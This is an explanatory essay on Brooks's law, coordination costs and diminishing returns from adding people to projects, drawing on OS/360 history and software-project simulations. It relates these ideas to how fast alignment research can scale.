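# Coordination costs and diminishing returns from adding people to research projects

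## Three ways in which extra people can help less than expected

Brooks's law is the claim that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The software engineer Fred Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, drew it from managing the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, and he warned that he was "oversimplifying outrageously". Economists study a similar problem when they ask how much faster knowledge advances with more researchers, as do computer scientists when they ask how much sooner a job ends with more processors. In both cases, speed usually grows more slowly than the number of researchers or processors.

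Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. In empirical work, researchers try out training methods, monitoring tools and tests on existing models. Other work is conceptual and looks for the ideas or theory needed to state the problem properly. The results are useful only if they arrive before the systems that need them, and nobody knows when those systems will arrive. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems which speed up AI research could bring the dangers of advanced AI sooner, leaving less time to avoid them.

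If extra people can substitute for time, a field that starts late can catch up by hiring, and a funder can wait and spend more later. Otherwise, even a large amount of money buys little if it arrives in the last two years. AI systems may not make up for a late start either. *Can we safely automate alignment research* raises the possibility that AI able to help across the sciences will arrive only after too much of the time for alignment research has passed.

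The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), called this worry serial depth. Some work has many stages that must be completed in order, which is a reason to start early. Ord cited Brooks's book on this point, but he was less certain of this factor than of the others he discussed. The business examples he knew of lasted a couple of years at most, and people who start work long before a problem arises understand it poorly and may spend years on the wrong one. Alignment researchers disagree about how to respond to a shortage of time. Nate Soares, in *A note about differential technological development*, treats calendar time as a key resource that extra staff cannot replace, at least for theoretical work, while Ryan Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, concludes that the field should divide its work more.

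### Well-specified and open-ended work

Brooks wrote mostly about well-specified work, where people know the goal, the parts and the test of success before they start. Writing a compiler for an established programming language comes close, because the language standard fixes what the compiler must do, compilers have conventional parts, and a test suite shows whether the compiler works. Brooks's rule of thumb for schedules gave a third of the time to planning, but *The Mythical Man-Month* adds that this third would not cover research or the exploration of totally new techniques.

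In open-ended research, part of the task is to find the right question, concepts or test of success. A team that wants to establish whether a language model is honest must first decide what honesty would mean for a language model, and it may drop its first definition halfway through. The team cannot divide up the work at the start because it does not yet know what the parts are.

One commenter on Soares's note described the state of alignment as "very far from being a well-specified engineering problem", but thought that once somebody has invented a workable framework, an enormous amount of engineering talent could work on it in parallel. If that is right, the number of people who can usefully work on a problem changes over time, and a figure from the late stage is a poor guide to the early one.

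### Output per person, total output and the finish date

Discussions of Brooks's law often confuse three claims. The first is that output per person falls as a group grows. The second is that total output falls, so the larger group gets less done in a month than the smaller one did. The third, which is the one Brooks made, is that the project finishes later than it would have without the added people.

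Falling output per person is the weakest of these claims, and it implies neither of the others. If one person produces 1 unit a month and ten people produce 8, each of the ten is a fifth less productive than one person alone, but the group still produces eight times as much. Whether that is a bad result depends on what is scarce. Output per person matters to someone with a fixed budget and no deadline, because it determines how much work each salary buys, but someone with a deadline and plenty of money should take all ten.

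Adding people can also raise a team's monthly output in the long run but still delay the project, depending on when they arrive and how much work is left. The delay comes from ramp-up cost, the output lost while newcomers learn the work and experienced members teach them. In an invented example, five people produce 5 units of work a month between them, and two more join. For two months the newcomers produce nothing and each takes up all of one experienced colleague's time, so the team produces 3 units a month. After that the seven produce 6 units a month, which is less per person than before. If 10 units remained when the newcomers joined, the original five would have finished in two months, and the seven need about two and two-thirds. If 60 units remained, the five would have needed twelve months, and the seven need eleven. In this example, the new hires delay the project if the original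 team had less than six months of work left and speed it up if the team had more.

AI systems may need much less ramp-up. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that new copies of a model can start with the same trained network and background material as existing copies, without years of education or onboarding. Three other mechanisms remain, each with a simple formula.

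### Communication cost

Communication cost is the working time members spend keeping one another informed and fitting their work together. It can grow faster than the group because the number of pairs of members does. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten people and 1,225 for fifty.

As an illustration, and not a measurement of any real team, suppose each person loses 2% of working time for every colleague. Someone with nine colleagues then has 82% of the working week left. Total output, counted in full-time people working alone, is

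*n*(1 − 0.02(*n* − 1)).

Ten people produce 8.2 times as much as one person working alone. Total output peaks at 13 times one person's, with 25 or 26 people, and fifty people produce only as much as one. Output per person falls from the second member on, but total output keeps rising until the peak.

The eleventh member works at 80% of full output and takes up 2% of each of the ten others' time, so the group gains 0.6 of one person's full output. The twenty-sixth works at 50%, but the 25 others together lose the same amount, so the group gains nothing. A manager who looked only at the new member's own work would not notice this loss.

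The peak's position depends entirely on the 2%. At 1%, output would peak at 25.5, with 50 or 51 people. The formula also assumes that everybody deals with everybody else, which requires the most coordination. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* that when messages pass through one coordinator, the number of channels grows in line with *n* instead of with its square, but the coordinator becomes a bottleneck. The formula also leaves out ramp-up, indivisible work and duplication, and assumes that everyone arrives fully trained and can take on any task.

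### Indivisible work and Amdahl's law

Indivisible work cannot be shared out because its steps must be done in order or in one person's head. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. However many engineers it assigns, they will not manage this in ten minutes. Somebody has to identify possible improvements, make them and test them, and it will probably take several rounds before the production line runs better.

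Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the greatest speed-up possible when a fixed share of the work cannot be divided. If *p* is the share that can be divided among *n* workers, the speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*).

If a job would take one person 100 days, and 10 days of that work cannot be divided among people, ten people would need 10 days for the indivisible part and 9 for the rest. They would finish in 19 days, 5.3 times as fast as one person. Ninety people would need 11 days. However many people are added, the job will take more than 10 days, so the speed-up never reaches tenfold. Mieczkowski and colleagues calculate that the limit is twentyfold when 95% of the work is divisible, and only twofold when half of it is.

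Amdahl's law accounts only for indivisible work. It leaves out the time people spend talking to each other, the time newcomers need to become productive, and duplicated work, so under this law, adding people never reduces total output. Extra people are idle during the indivisible steps, which wastes their time but doesn't delay the project. Gunther's Universal Scalability Law, also from computer science, accounts for coordination as well, so the speed-up can peak and then decline.

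Amdahl's law is difficult to apply to research because someone has to know *p*. In well-specified work, a planner can estimate it by listing the tasks and marking which ones must wait for others, but in open-ended research people often discover the dependencies as they go. This share can also change. Trammell observes that an accurate enough simulator of the factory's production line would let engineers test many changes at once instead of taking turns.

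### Duplication and the returns exponent

Duplication is effort lost because several people do or find the same thing. It matters more in research than in most work because everyone can use a result once it is found. A second identical house shelters a second family, but, as Trammell remarks, two copies of a paper or blueprint are no more valuable than one.

Adding researchers can lead to duplicated work, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect. *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 1999) describes how this can happen by accident, as when two researchers independently find the same improvement to inkjet printing. It can also happen deliberately in a patent race, where firms run parallel programmes because only the winner gets the patent. Each firm decides how much to spend as if its spending had no effect on the productivity of research, so it doesn't account for the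 duplication it causes the others.

The usual formula for this is a power law in which the rate of progress is proportional to *n*^λ, where *n* is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) is the returns exponent. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is below 1, returns diminish. With λ = 0.5, for example, four times as many researchers make progress twice as fast, so each contributes half as much as before.

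This λ describes researchers who work at the same time. Separately, a field can slow down because its easier discoveries have already been made. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write the standard model, due to the economist Charles Jones, as the product of *L*^λ, for the researchers at work now, and *A*^(1−β), for the level that technology has already reached. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) acknowledges that the two effects are hard to tell apart in historical data. The number of researchers and the level of technology rose over the same decades, so a lower λ means that harder ideas explain less of the slowdown.

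λ can also fall below 1 when nobody duplicates work. In *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*, Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026) model researchers who take turns at random moments. Anyone level with the leaders moves knowledge one step forward, and anyone behind spends the turn catching up. Nobody in this version repeats a discovery, yet the community's speed grows only as the square root of its size, from about 8 steps per unit of time with 100 researchers to 16 with 400. The loss is a communication cost, the time people spend absorbing each other's results. In a second version, researchers do not know who is ahead, so they choose at random whether to learn or to discover, and whom to learn from. The community's speed then has a ceiling, however many researchers are added. The paper contains no data on real researchers, but it shows that λ = 0.5 can arise from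 more than one mechanism.

The power law ignores when people joined, so it leaves out ramp-up. It also has no peak and no ceiling. As long as λ is above zero, more people always mean more total progress, so anyone who fits this formula to data assumes from the start that adding people never reduces total output. Trammell objects to the missing ceiling in particular. In the standard models, technology can advance at any speed given enough researchers, and his robot factory example shows why that is implausible.

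The table sets the three formulas side by side, with the output or speed of one person as 1.

| People | 2% of time lost per colleague | 10% of work indivisible | Power law, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.96 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 8.2 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| 25 | 13.0 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 0 (from 51 people on) | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 9.9 | 31.6 |

Output per person falls in every column, so finding that it falls does not show which column describes a project. The difference between the columns is large for a field that starts late. Under the power law with λ = 0.5, a field with half the time left needs four times as many people and twice as many person-years. A field with a tenth of the time left needs a hundred times as many people, which is expensive but possible with enough money. If 10% of the work is indivisible, the job cannot be done in a tenth of the time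 on any budget. In the communication example, each person hired after the twenty-sixth slows the work down.

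## IBM's OS/360 and the argument Brooks drew from it

OS/360 was the operating system for System/360, a family of computers IBM released in the 1960s. It combined a control program, which ran users' jobs and managed memory and disks, with compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions. Brooks had managed the hardware before he took over the software in 1964. He left IBM in 1965, as he had agreed when he took the job, and F. M. Trapnell ran the project until 1968.

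According to *The Mythical Man-Month*, over 1,000 people worked on OS/360 at its peak, including writers, machine operators, clerks and secretaries as well as programmers. Between 1963 and 1966 they put in about 5,000 person-years. The system was late, used more memory than planned, cost several times what IBM had expected and did not run well until it had gone through several releases. Brooks traced most of the flaws to the design of the control program in 1964 and 1965, and took the blame for them.

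Brooks added programmers as the project slipped, and later concluded that this had delayed it further. He called a different staffing decision, about who should write the control program's external specifications, a "multimillion-dollar mistake". These specifications were the detailed account of what the program would do for its users, and had to be written before it could be built. The architecture manager had ten good people and wanted ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. The control program manager said his 150 people could write the specifications on schedule with the architects coordinating, and would otherwise sit idle for ten months. The architecture manager replied that the larger group would also be three months late and would do worse work. Brooks chose the larger group, and the architecture manager was right on both counts.

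So 150 people needed the same ten months that the team of ten had asked for. Brooks estimated that the incoherent design then added a year to debugging. Both comparisons rest on judgement, since nobody reran the project with the ten architects in charge. This is also not quite an instance of Brooks's law, because nobody joined a project that was already late.

The book also describes how communication took up programmers' time on OS/360. Each programmer kept a copy of the project workbook, which held all the specifications and memoranda. Within six months it was about five feet thick. Programmers had to file about 150 pages of changes by hand each day, which took up a significant part of the working day until the project switched to microfiche.

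Even so, people missed important things. Managers had limited how much memory each programmer could use but not how often a program could fetch pieces of itself from disk, so programmers who ran out of memory moved code to disk. Once a simulation of the whole system began to work, it showed one compiler processing five statements a minute. Brooks blamed poor communication, which had left people trying to meet their own targets without thinking about the customer.

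### Why people and months are not interchangeable

Managers measured software jobs in man-months, the work one person does in a month. Brooks objected that a job's cost is the number of people times the number of months, but its progress is not. He distinguished four kinds of task:

- Fully divisible work, such as picking cotton, needs no communication among the workers. Twice as many people finish in half the time.
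- Indivisible work takes as long as it takes. His example was pregnancy, which lasts nine months however many women a manager assigns to it. He thought much of software was like this, because debugging goes in sequence.
- Some work divides but needs communication. More people finish sooner, though by less than an even trade of people for months.
- In heavily interrelated work, communication can cancel the gain from dividing the job, and past some team size each extra person delays the finish.

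Brooks put large software systems in the last group. He divided the burden of communication into training and intercommunication. Training grows in proportion to the number of people, since each of them has to learn the technology, the goals and the plan. If every part of the job must fit with every other part, intercommunication grows with the number of pairs, *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so three people need three times as much as two. Meetings of three or four people add still more.

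He drew these relationships as curves without numbers. One way to write the last of them is to suppose that a job contains *W* person-months of work, that each person needs *t* months of training, and that each pair uses up *c* person-months on coordination. If the team shares all this evenly, it finishes in

*W*/*n* + *t* + *c*(*n* − 1)/2 months.

Suppose a project needs 100 person-months of work, plus one month of training per person and a tenth of a person-month of coordination per pair. Ten people then need about eleven and a half months, 45 people need 5.4, and 100 people need about seven. When everybody starts together, training adds the same month to every team, so only the coordination between pairs can make a larger team slower. Brooks's law, however, concerns people who join partway through a project, and his own example of a late project depends on training and does not use the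 pair count.

### A twelve-month job that slips

In the example, a manager estimates a job at 12 person-months and gives it to three people for four months, with a milestone at the end of each month. They reach the first milestone after two months instead of one. If the manager underestimated only the first part, 9 person-months remain. Finishing them in the two months left would take four and a half people, so the manager hires two more. If the manager underestimated every part by half, 18 person-months remain, and finishing on time would take nine people.

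In the smaller problem, the two newcomers spend a month learning the job, and one of the three experienced people spends it teaching them. Training therefore takes three person-months that were not in the plan, and only two people do the original work that month. At the end of the third month, 7 person-months of work remain, with five trained people and one month to go. The manager also has to divide a three-part job into five, which discards some finished work and lengthens testing. Brooks concluded that the product would be just as late as if nobody had joined.

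The manager would have had to add four people to meet the original date if training were the only extra work, and more to cover re-dividing the work and extra testing. The team would then have at least seven members, and Brooks thought a team of seven needs a different kind of organisation from a team of three.

He left the larger problem as an exercise for the reader. The table shows results for both problems, calculated from his figures. The calculation for the larger problem assumes that all three experienced people spend the whole third month teaching.

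| | Only the first part underestimated | Whole job underestimated |
|---|---|---|
| Work left after two months | 9 person-months | 18 person-months |
| Original three finish after | 5 months | 8 months |
| Enlarged team | 5 people | 9 people |
| Enlarged team finishes after, counting training only | 4.4 months | 5 months |
| Extra work that would cancel the gain | 3 person-months | 27 person-months |

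Training alone makes both projects miss the four-month deadline, but it doesn't make either later than it would have been with three people. For the smaller problem, Brooks's conclusion holds if re-dividing the work and extra testing take about 3 person-months, a third of the work that was left. That is plausible, though he gave no measurement. For the larger problem, they would have to take 27 person-months, one and a half times the work remaining. Brooks wrote that "without a doubt" adding people would give a poorer product, later, than rescheduling with the original three, but his numbers do not show that for a single round of hiring.

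Brooks's argument is stronger if the manager hires repeatedly. At the end of the third month the team has missed another milestone, and the manager is tempted to add more people, who also need someone to train them and their own share of the work. A manager who does this every month may never have a trained team. Brooks preferred to set a new date with enough slack that it would not slip again, or to reduce the scope openly before a hurried team reduced it by skimping on design and testing.

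O'Reilly's *Notes and References*, an online text of the book's endnotes, includes two rules of thumb from people who ran such projects. V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories estimated that a large project can increase its staff by 30 percent a year before growth strains its informal channels of communication. At that rate, a project would take more than two and a half years to double in size. Fernando Corbató of MIT expected a long project to lose and replace 20 percent of its people each year, so newcomers must be brought up to speed even when the team is not growing.

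### The productivity figures

The data on large teams in *The Mythical Man-Month* all concern output per person. Joel Aron, a manager at IBM, compared nine systems that had each been built by more than 25 programmers. Programmers produced about 10,000 instructions per person-year where they and the parts of the system interacted very little, 5,000 where there was some interaction, and 1,500 where there was a lot.

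John Harr of Bell Telephone Laboratories reported programmer productivity on four programs from one telephone switching system. The two control programs took four years and had 83 and 60 programmers, who wrote 515 and 630 words of code per person-year. The two language translators took under three years and had 9 and 13 programmers, who wrote about 2,250 words per person-year. On OS/360, the control program groups wrote 600 to 800 instructions per person-year and the compiler groups 2,000 to 3,000, though Brooks said his records were less detailed than Harr's.

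These figures fit the idea that interaction takes up a lot of working time, but they also fit another explanation. Control programs are harder to write than translators, and managers give harder programs more people. Brooks raised this himself and wrote that one can't be sure which was cause and which effect. The figures therefore cannot show what would have happened to the same control program with half the staff.

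There was also no direct measurement of communication cost. Charles Portman, a software manager at the British firm ICL, found that his teams' jobs were taking twice as long as planned, and asked them to log their time. They spent only half the working week programming and debugging. The other half included meetings and paperwork, but also sickness, broken machines and short unrelated jobs, most of which have little to do with team size.

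Brooks's law has sceptics, which is unsurprising given how little evidence there is for it. An article in Communications of the ACM lists it among the "revered truths" that deserve questioning, and describes nearly all the advice in Brooks's book as trivial or wrong.

### The surgical team

Brooks concluded that as few minds as possible should design a system. He cited an experiment by Sackman, Erikson and Grant in which the best of a group of experienced programmers were about ten times as productive as the worst. That favours a small team of excellent people, but he showed that such a team would be too slow for a job like OS/360. If ten people were each seven times as productive as the average, and gained another factor of seven because they had so little coordinating to do, the 5,000 person-years of work would still take them ten years, and the product might be obsolete by then.

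Brooks took his compromise from Harlan Mills, a colleague at IBM. Mills proposed to organise programmers like a surgical team, in which one person cuts and the others assist. The "surgeon" designs, writes, tests and documents the program. A "copilot" knows all the code and argues over the design but is responsible for none of the code. Eight others support them: an administrator, an editor, two secretaries, a clerk who keeps the records, a toolsmith, a tester and an expert on the programming language. Two programmers who split a job have to negotiate the boundary and settle their differences. The surgical team avoids this because nobody divides the problem and the surgeon makes the decisions.

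A project of 200 people then consists of twenty such teams, and only the twenty surgeons have to agree on the design. Twenty people form 190 pairs, while 200 people form 19,900. Brooks put a system architect above the surgeons, who would settle what the user sees and leave the teams to decide how to build it. His evidence was one small trial, reported by F. T. Baker, with "phenomenally good results", but it did not test whether twenty teams could build something the size of OS/360.

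### Conceptual integrity and open-ended work

All this was meant to achieve conceptual integrity. A system has conceptual integrity when every part reflects the same ideas, so that someone who has learned one part can guess how the next will behave. Brooks thought this was the most important consideration in system design, and that designers should leave out even good features that do not fit. He held that it requires the design to come from one person, or from a very few people who agree.

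This is partly a claim about open-ended work. Programmers who implement a specification have a known goal, but the architect who writes it has to find concepts that unify a large number of functions, and no test suite can show when those concepts are the right ones. Writing the OS/360 specification was work of this sort, and it took 150 people ten months, the same time forecast for a team of ten.

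In the 1995 edition of *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks extended the claim to "any complex construct", with aircraft and the Global Positioning System among his examples. He also withdrew the first edition's assumption that a project goes through design, coding and testing only once. He now wrote that builders find faults in a design as they build it, and that the architect must then go back and change it, perhaps several times. If so, a software project stays partly open-ended for much longer than his original schedule implied.

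Brooks's argument applies only partly to research. An architect can make a design coherent by leaving things out, and users may be glad of it, but a researcher who leaves out an awkward finding to keep a theory tidy makes the theory worse. A system also has to present a single design to its users, whereas a scientific field can keep several incompatible theories going and wait to see which survives. The argument is therefore a reason to keep the conceptual core of one project in a few heads, but not a reason to limit a field to a few such projects, provided it can find a surgeon to lead each one.

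Brooks thought implementers could start work before the architect finished the specification. Once they know roughly what the system will do and how fast and large it may be, they can begin on algorithms, data structures and tools.

### How many pairs have to talk

The number of pairs is an upper bound on the links a project must maintain because, as Brooks wrote in 1975, the purpose of organisation is to reduce the communication a project needs. In a strict hierarchy, fifty people have 49 reporting lines instead of 1,225 pairs. Brooks added that real communication follows a network that the organisation chart barely approximates, which is why every large project forms committees and task forces. A project of fifty probably needs between 49 and 1,225 links, depending on the design.

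David Parnas, a computer scientist then at Carnegie-Mellon University, had proposed reducing it further by showing each programmer only the interfaces of other people's modules, meaning the agreed ways of calling on them, and not how they worked inside. The OS/360 project had done the opposite, giving everyone a workbook that grew past 10,000 pages. In 1975 Brooks called Parnas's idea a recipe for disaster, because it required a project to define every interface completely and precisely. In *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*, Brooks (1995) took this back: "Parnas was right, and I was wrong." He now thought that hiding the inside of modules was the only way to raise the level of software design, and that it made a system easier to change.

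His earlier objection still partly applies where people do not yet know what the modules should be. A team that draws the boundaries in the wrong place hides from its members what they need to discuss. Modular design reduces the effort of communication most in well-specified work, but in open-ended research somebody has to discover the boundaries first.

### What Brooks kept in 1995

Brooks's law does not cover projects that start with a large staff or hire early. In the 1995 edition of *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks accepted that hiring early is much safer than hiring late. He also reported a simulation by Abdel-Hamid and Madnick in which adding people always raised a late project's cost but did not always delay it further. He still called the law "the best zeroth-order approximation to the truth", meaning a rough first guess to stop managers from hiring by reflex.

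That edition also restates the three ways in which adding people increases the total effort: the work and disruption of dividing the job again, training, and extra communication. Later accounts often replace the first of these with indivisible work, which limits how much extra people can help, whereas dividing the job again can push the finish date back because it destroys work the team has already done. Brooks complained that the simulations left out this re-division, though he had often found it far from trivial.

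Brooks came close to identifying another cause when he discussed projects that companies had moved from one laboratory to another. He knew of about half a dozen, and none had succeeded. Each new team had good documentation, well-advanced designs and some of the original people, but in effect started over. Brooks attributed this to the loss of "fusion", the bond that forms when a team works together. Half a dozen remembered cases are thin evidence, but they are hard to explain by missing information alone.

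In *A fourth explanation to Brooks' Law*, the software researcher Lucas Gren (2019) develops a similar idea using the psychologist Susan Wheelan's four stages of a working group's development. At first, members depend on their leader and try to work out who the others are. They then quarrel over goals and roles, settle into a structure based on what each of them is good at, and finally do their most productive work. When somebody joins, the group falls back to an earlier stage and has to settle its roles and norms again. Most of those norms are unspoken, so a newcomer can't learn them from a document, and a team with a deadline may not have time to pass them on.

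If this is right, a new member sets back the whole team, even if that person already knows the work. The evidence is indirect. Groups that score high on Wheelan's questionnaire for the last stage tend to finish projects faster, and in one study of intensive care units, such teams saved more patients. These studies compare groups but do not measure how far a group falls back when a person joins, or for how long.

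Gren also reinterprets Scott Berkun's list of exceptions to Brooks's law. Berkun would consider adding a programmer late if that person knew the code and was friends with half the team. Friendship would shorten the social adjustment, but knowing the code would shorten ordinary training, so the example fits both explanations. A trial could compare strangers who know the code with friends of the team who do not. Gren reported no data of his own and asked other researchers to measure group development in projects that add people late.

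## Late commercial software projects

Managers of late projects often add staff, which Brooks advised against. *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (McConnell, 1999) cites a British survey of "runaway" projects, which had overrun their planned schedule or budget by more than 30%. About half of their managers had tried to recover by adding staff. Steve McConnell, who writes on software management, had repeated Brooks's law for years but no longer believed it.

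He described a typical case. A project has a twelve-month schedule, and in month 9 the developers say they are 75% done and that new people would only delay them. In month 11 they admit they will miss the date, so the manager adds two people and promises the software for month 14. The team releases it in month 16 with features missing, and the developers blame the manager for ignoring Brooks's law.

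McConnell questioned the date used to judge this project late. Month 14 was a guess, and nobody knows when the original team would have finished. He cited a Standish Group report in which business systems overran their schedules by 120% on average, even though more than half of the late projects had dropped significant features. When estimates are this poor, a project can miss its revised date even if the new people helped it finish sooner than the original team would have.

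Poor tracking also makes it hard to tell how close a project is to completion. McConnell wrote that most project teams believe they are 90% complete for the last half of the project. A team that expects to finish in three weeks turns down help because nobody new could learn the job in time, and is still working six months later. McConnell accepted that every project reaches a point after which adding staff does harm, but thought it came later than Brooks had claimed.

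McConnell's argument weakens the evidence for Brooks's law, but it does not show that adding people helps. A manager who does not know when the original team would have finished cannot tell whether the newcomers sped the project up or slowed it down. *Using System Dynamics in Business Simulation Training Games* (Han, 1997) describes a training game in which extra workers slowed a simulated project. A project manager at General Electric said that when this happens in a real plant or office, managers tell themselves that they added the wrong people.

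### Abdel-Hamid's simulated project

One way round this problem is to simulate a project several times with different staffing. Tarek Abdel-Hamid built a model for doing this in his 1984 doctoral thesis at MIT and developed it with Stuart Madnick. *On the Utility of Historical Project Statistics for Cost and Schedule Estimation* (Abdel-Hamid, 1990) explains that the model draws on interviews with project managers in five organisations and has more than 100 causal links. The model tracks staff, remaining work and errors over time, and a change in one affects the others.

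The simulated manager bases hiring on an estimate of the number of people needed, which is the work that seems to be left divided by the time left. Recruitment takes time, and the manager will not hire more newcomers than the experienced staff can absorb. Managers also want to keep the team stable, and the weight they give this changes during the project. Early on, they tend to measure progress by how much effort the team has spent, so their reports match the plan. They discover the shortfall late, which is when they want to hire.

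The model includes both ramp-up cost and communication cost. Lin, Abdel-Hamid and Sherif (1992), in *Software-Engineering Process Simulation Model (SEPS)*, give a formula for communication cost in a similar model, built at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In a team of *S* people, each person's output is multiplied by

1.03e^(−0.02*S*).

Under the formula, each person produces 84% of their normal output in a team of ten and 38% in a team of fifty. If nothing else changed, total output would peak at fifty people and then fall. The formula comes from interviews and earlier publications, so the peak is an assumption of the model and was not observed in a fifty-person team.

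In the same model, people spend about 60% of their working time on the project when it is on schedule and up to all of it when it is late, so a late team can raise its output by as much as two-thirds without hiring anyone. But people under schedule pressure make more mistakes, as do inexperienced staff. If reviewers miss an error, later work that relies on it contains further errors. Hiring can therefore produce more code in the short run but leave the team with more to repair.

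Abdel-Hamid tested his model on DE-A, a project at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center to write software for processing a satellite's data and controlling the satellite's orientation. NASA was not one of the five organisations he had used to build the model. The project's managers first estimated 16,000 instructions, but the finished program had 24,400. They kept to the original schedule through most of the design and coding, and hired heavily towards the end because NASA required all software to be finished 90 days before launch.

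The simulation closely reproduced the project's staffing, cost estimates and schedule. That is encouraging, but a model with over 100 links could probably match one project's history under several sets of assumptions.

Abdel-Hamid then reran the project with two other plans, both with a deadline of 237 working days. One budgeted 1,305 person-days of work, the estimate from the cost model COCOMO, and the other budgeted 3,500. The bigger budget led the simulated manager to assemble a large team early and keep it fairly stable. With the smaller budget, the manager started with fewer people and hired more towards the end.

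| | Planned days | Planned person-days | Final days | Final person-days | Average staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real DE-A project | 320 | 1,100 | 380 | 2,200 | 5.8 |
| Simulation, small budget | 237 | 1,305 | 316 | 2,588 | 8.2 |
| Simulation, large budget | 237 | 3,500 | 243 | 3,516 | 14.5 |

The large-budget team finished 73 working days before the small-budget team but used 928 more person-days, or about 13 for each day saved. Its output per person was about a quarter lower. For a satellite with a fixed launch date, finishing earlier could justify the extra labor.

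These runs show the benefit of staffing up early but do not isolate the effect of hiring late, because Abdel-Hamid did not repeat the small-budget project without its late hires. In *The dynamics of software project staffing* (1989), he had used the model to test how far people and months were interchangeable on a real project. Brooks in 1995 cited Abdel-Hamid and Madnick's conclusion that late hiring always adds cost but does not always add delay.

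Another set of runs shows how a poor initial estimate increases the effort a project takes. Abdel-Hamid held the planned schedule at 380 days and lowered the budget step by step from 2,200 person-days. At first the total effort fell, because the team had less time for unnecessary features and slack. It was lowest with a budget of 1,900, which saved 234 person-days, or 10.6%. With smaller budgets it rose again, because the project began with too few people and had to hire more later.

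### When the remaining work has to be done in order

In *Brooks' Law Revisited*, Hsia, Hsu and Kung (1999) used the same kind of simulation to find out when adding people delays a project as well as raising its cost. They varied how much tasks had to wait for one another. Adding people always raised the cost, but it delayed the project only when enough of the tasks had to be done in sequence. The effect also depended on when people were added, and each simulated project had its own cut-off point for adding them.

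Adding people can delay a project when two of the mechanisms behind Brooks's law, training and indivisible work, combine. Indivisible work alone only leaves the extra people idle, but training them takes time that they cannot make up if they have nothing useful to do afterwards. Suppose three developers have to find and fix a chain of faults, each of which hides the next. A fourth person cannot start on a later fault, but the three still have to stop and explain the program. If the faults were independent, the fourth person could fix some of them and might make up for the lost time.

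McConnell thought well-run projects could add people later with less risk. Their documentation and designs are better, so newcomers need less training and managers can divide the work more easily.

Caulfield, Kohli and Maj (2004), in *Sociology in Software Engineering*, simulated a troubled project in which eight developers had 90 person-months of work. By a standard estimate, the work would take about 12 months, but the simulated team took just over 24. In a second run, the manager decided after the eighth month to hire four more developers. Output began to rise when they arrived in the tenth month, but the project finished only slightly sooner. Hiring eight developers instead of four brought the finish forward by only one more month.

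Caulfield and colleagues proposed rewording Brooks's law to say that adding people to a late project may not delay it but will help only marginally. However, their model's assumptions made it almost impossible for the results to show a delay. The model assumes that new hires work at 50% of capacity from their first day, at 75% after two months, and at 95% after six. Coordination takes an hour a week for each colleague they need to deal with. The model does not separately deduct the time experienced developers spend teaching, although this is the main source of lost time in Brooks's own example.

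The small size of the gain is also puzzling. If eight people have fourteen months of work left, twelve people of equal ability would need a little over nine months. The newcomers' slow start and the extra coordination would use up some of the difference, but not obviously nearly all of it. Caulfield and colleagues suspected "some constraining force" but did not identify it.

In another simulation, newcomers could differ in ability. *Reassessing Brooks' law through consideration of manpower abilities* (2011) reports that a late project can save significant time if the people who join are capable enough. The effect of hiring therefore depends on who is available, which a manager with a deadline may not be able to control.

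None of these simulations can show how often adding people delays a real project, because their results follow from assumptions about how fast people learn, how much they have to talk and how much of the work is sequential. In all of them, adding staff costs money. In the models of Abdel-Hamid and of Hsia and colleagues, it can either delay a project or speed it up. To predict which will happen, a manager has to know how much work is left and how much of it must be done in order, and people on late projects are often wrong about both.

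### Larger teams from the start

A manager can also plan from the start to use more people than usual and finish early, which is called schedule compression. In *A theorem of software engineering*, Meyer states that extra people can shorten a project by at most 25% of its nominal time. He attributes this limit to the early work of Barry Boehm, the software engineer who developed COCOMO, and to McConnell's 2006 book on estimation.

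The nominal time is what a good estimate gives for the most economical way of doing the job. In the basic version of COCOMO, which Abdel-Hamid used in his simulations, the formulas are

effort in person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of instructions)^1.05

time in months = 2.5 × (effort)^0.38.

For the 24,400 instructions of DE-A, they give 68.7 person-months of effort over 12.5 months, which works out to an average team of five or six people. Under Meyer's limit, no team could finish in less than about 9.4 months.

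These formulas also show why the time does not shrink in proportion to the number of people. A job that needs twice the effort has a nominal schedule only 30% longer, so it needs a team about 54% larger. The nominal schedule for a larger project therefore already assumes more people, and the 25% limit applies to any compression of that schedule.

Meyer calls the limit a theorem, though he says it is an empirical result. His evidence is a graph from McConnell's book with several curves, each from a published study or a cost model. The curves differ on how much money it takes to save a given amount of time, but none shows a time reduction of more than 25%. Some show that using a smaller team for longer lowers the cost, while others show that it raises the cost.

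Several curves with the same limit are stronger evidence than one person's experience, but weaker than several experiments. Each cost model is a set of formulas fitted to past projects or based on expert judgement. If the developers of two models used similar data, the models' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. It is safer to treat 25% as a rough limit on what software teams have managed than as a universal one.

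Meyer presents the limit as a replacement for Brooks's law, which he thinks describes bad management. But the two apply to different situations, because Brooks's law does not cover teams that are large from the start. A larger team could therefore have finished sooner even if enlarging the team now would delay the project.

Meyer himself notes that Brooks was writing about projects that were already late. He believes a competent manager can expand a team at that stage too, but a limit on schedules planned in advance does not test this belief or show how much time a badly planned project could recover. The real DE-A project took 380 days, against a nominal COCOMO estimate of 237. A better plan might have saved more than a quarter of the actual time without going below the nominal time.

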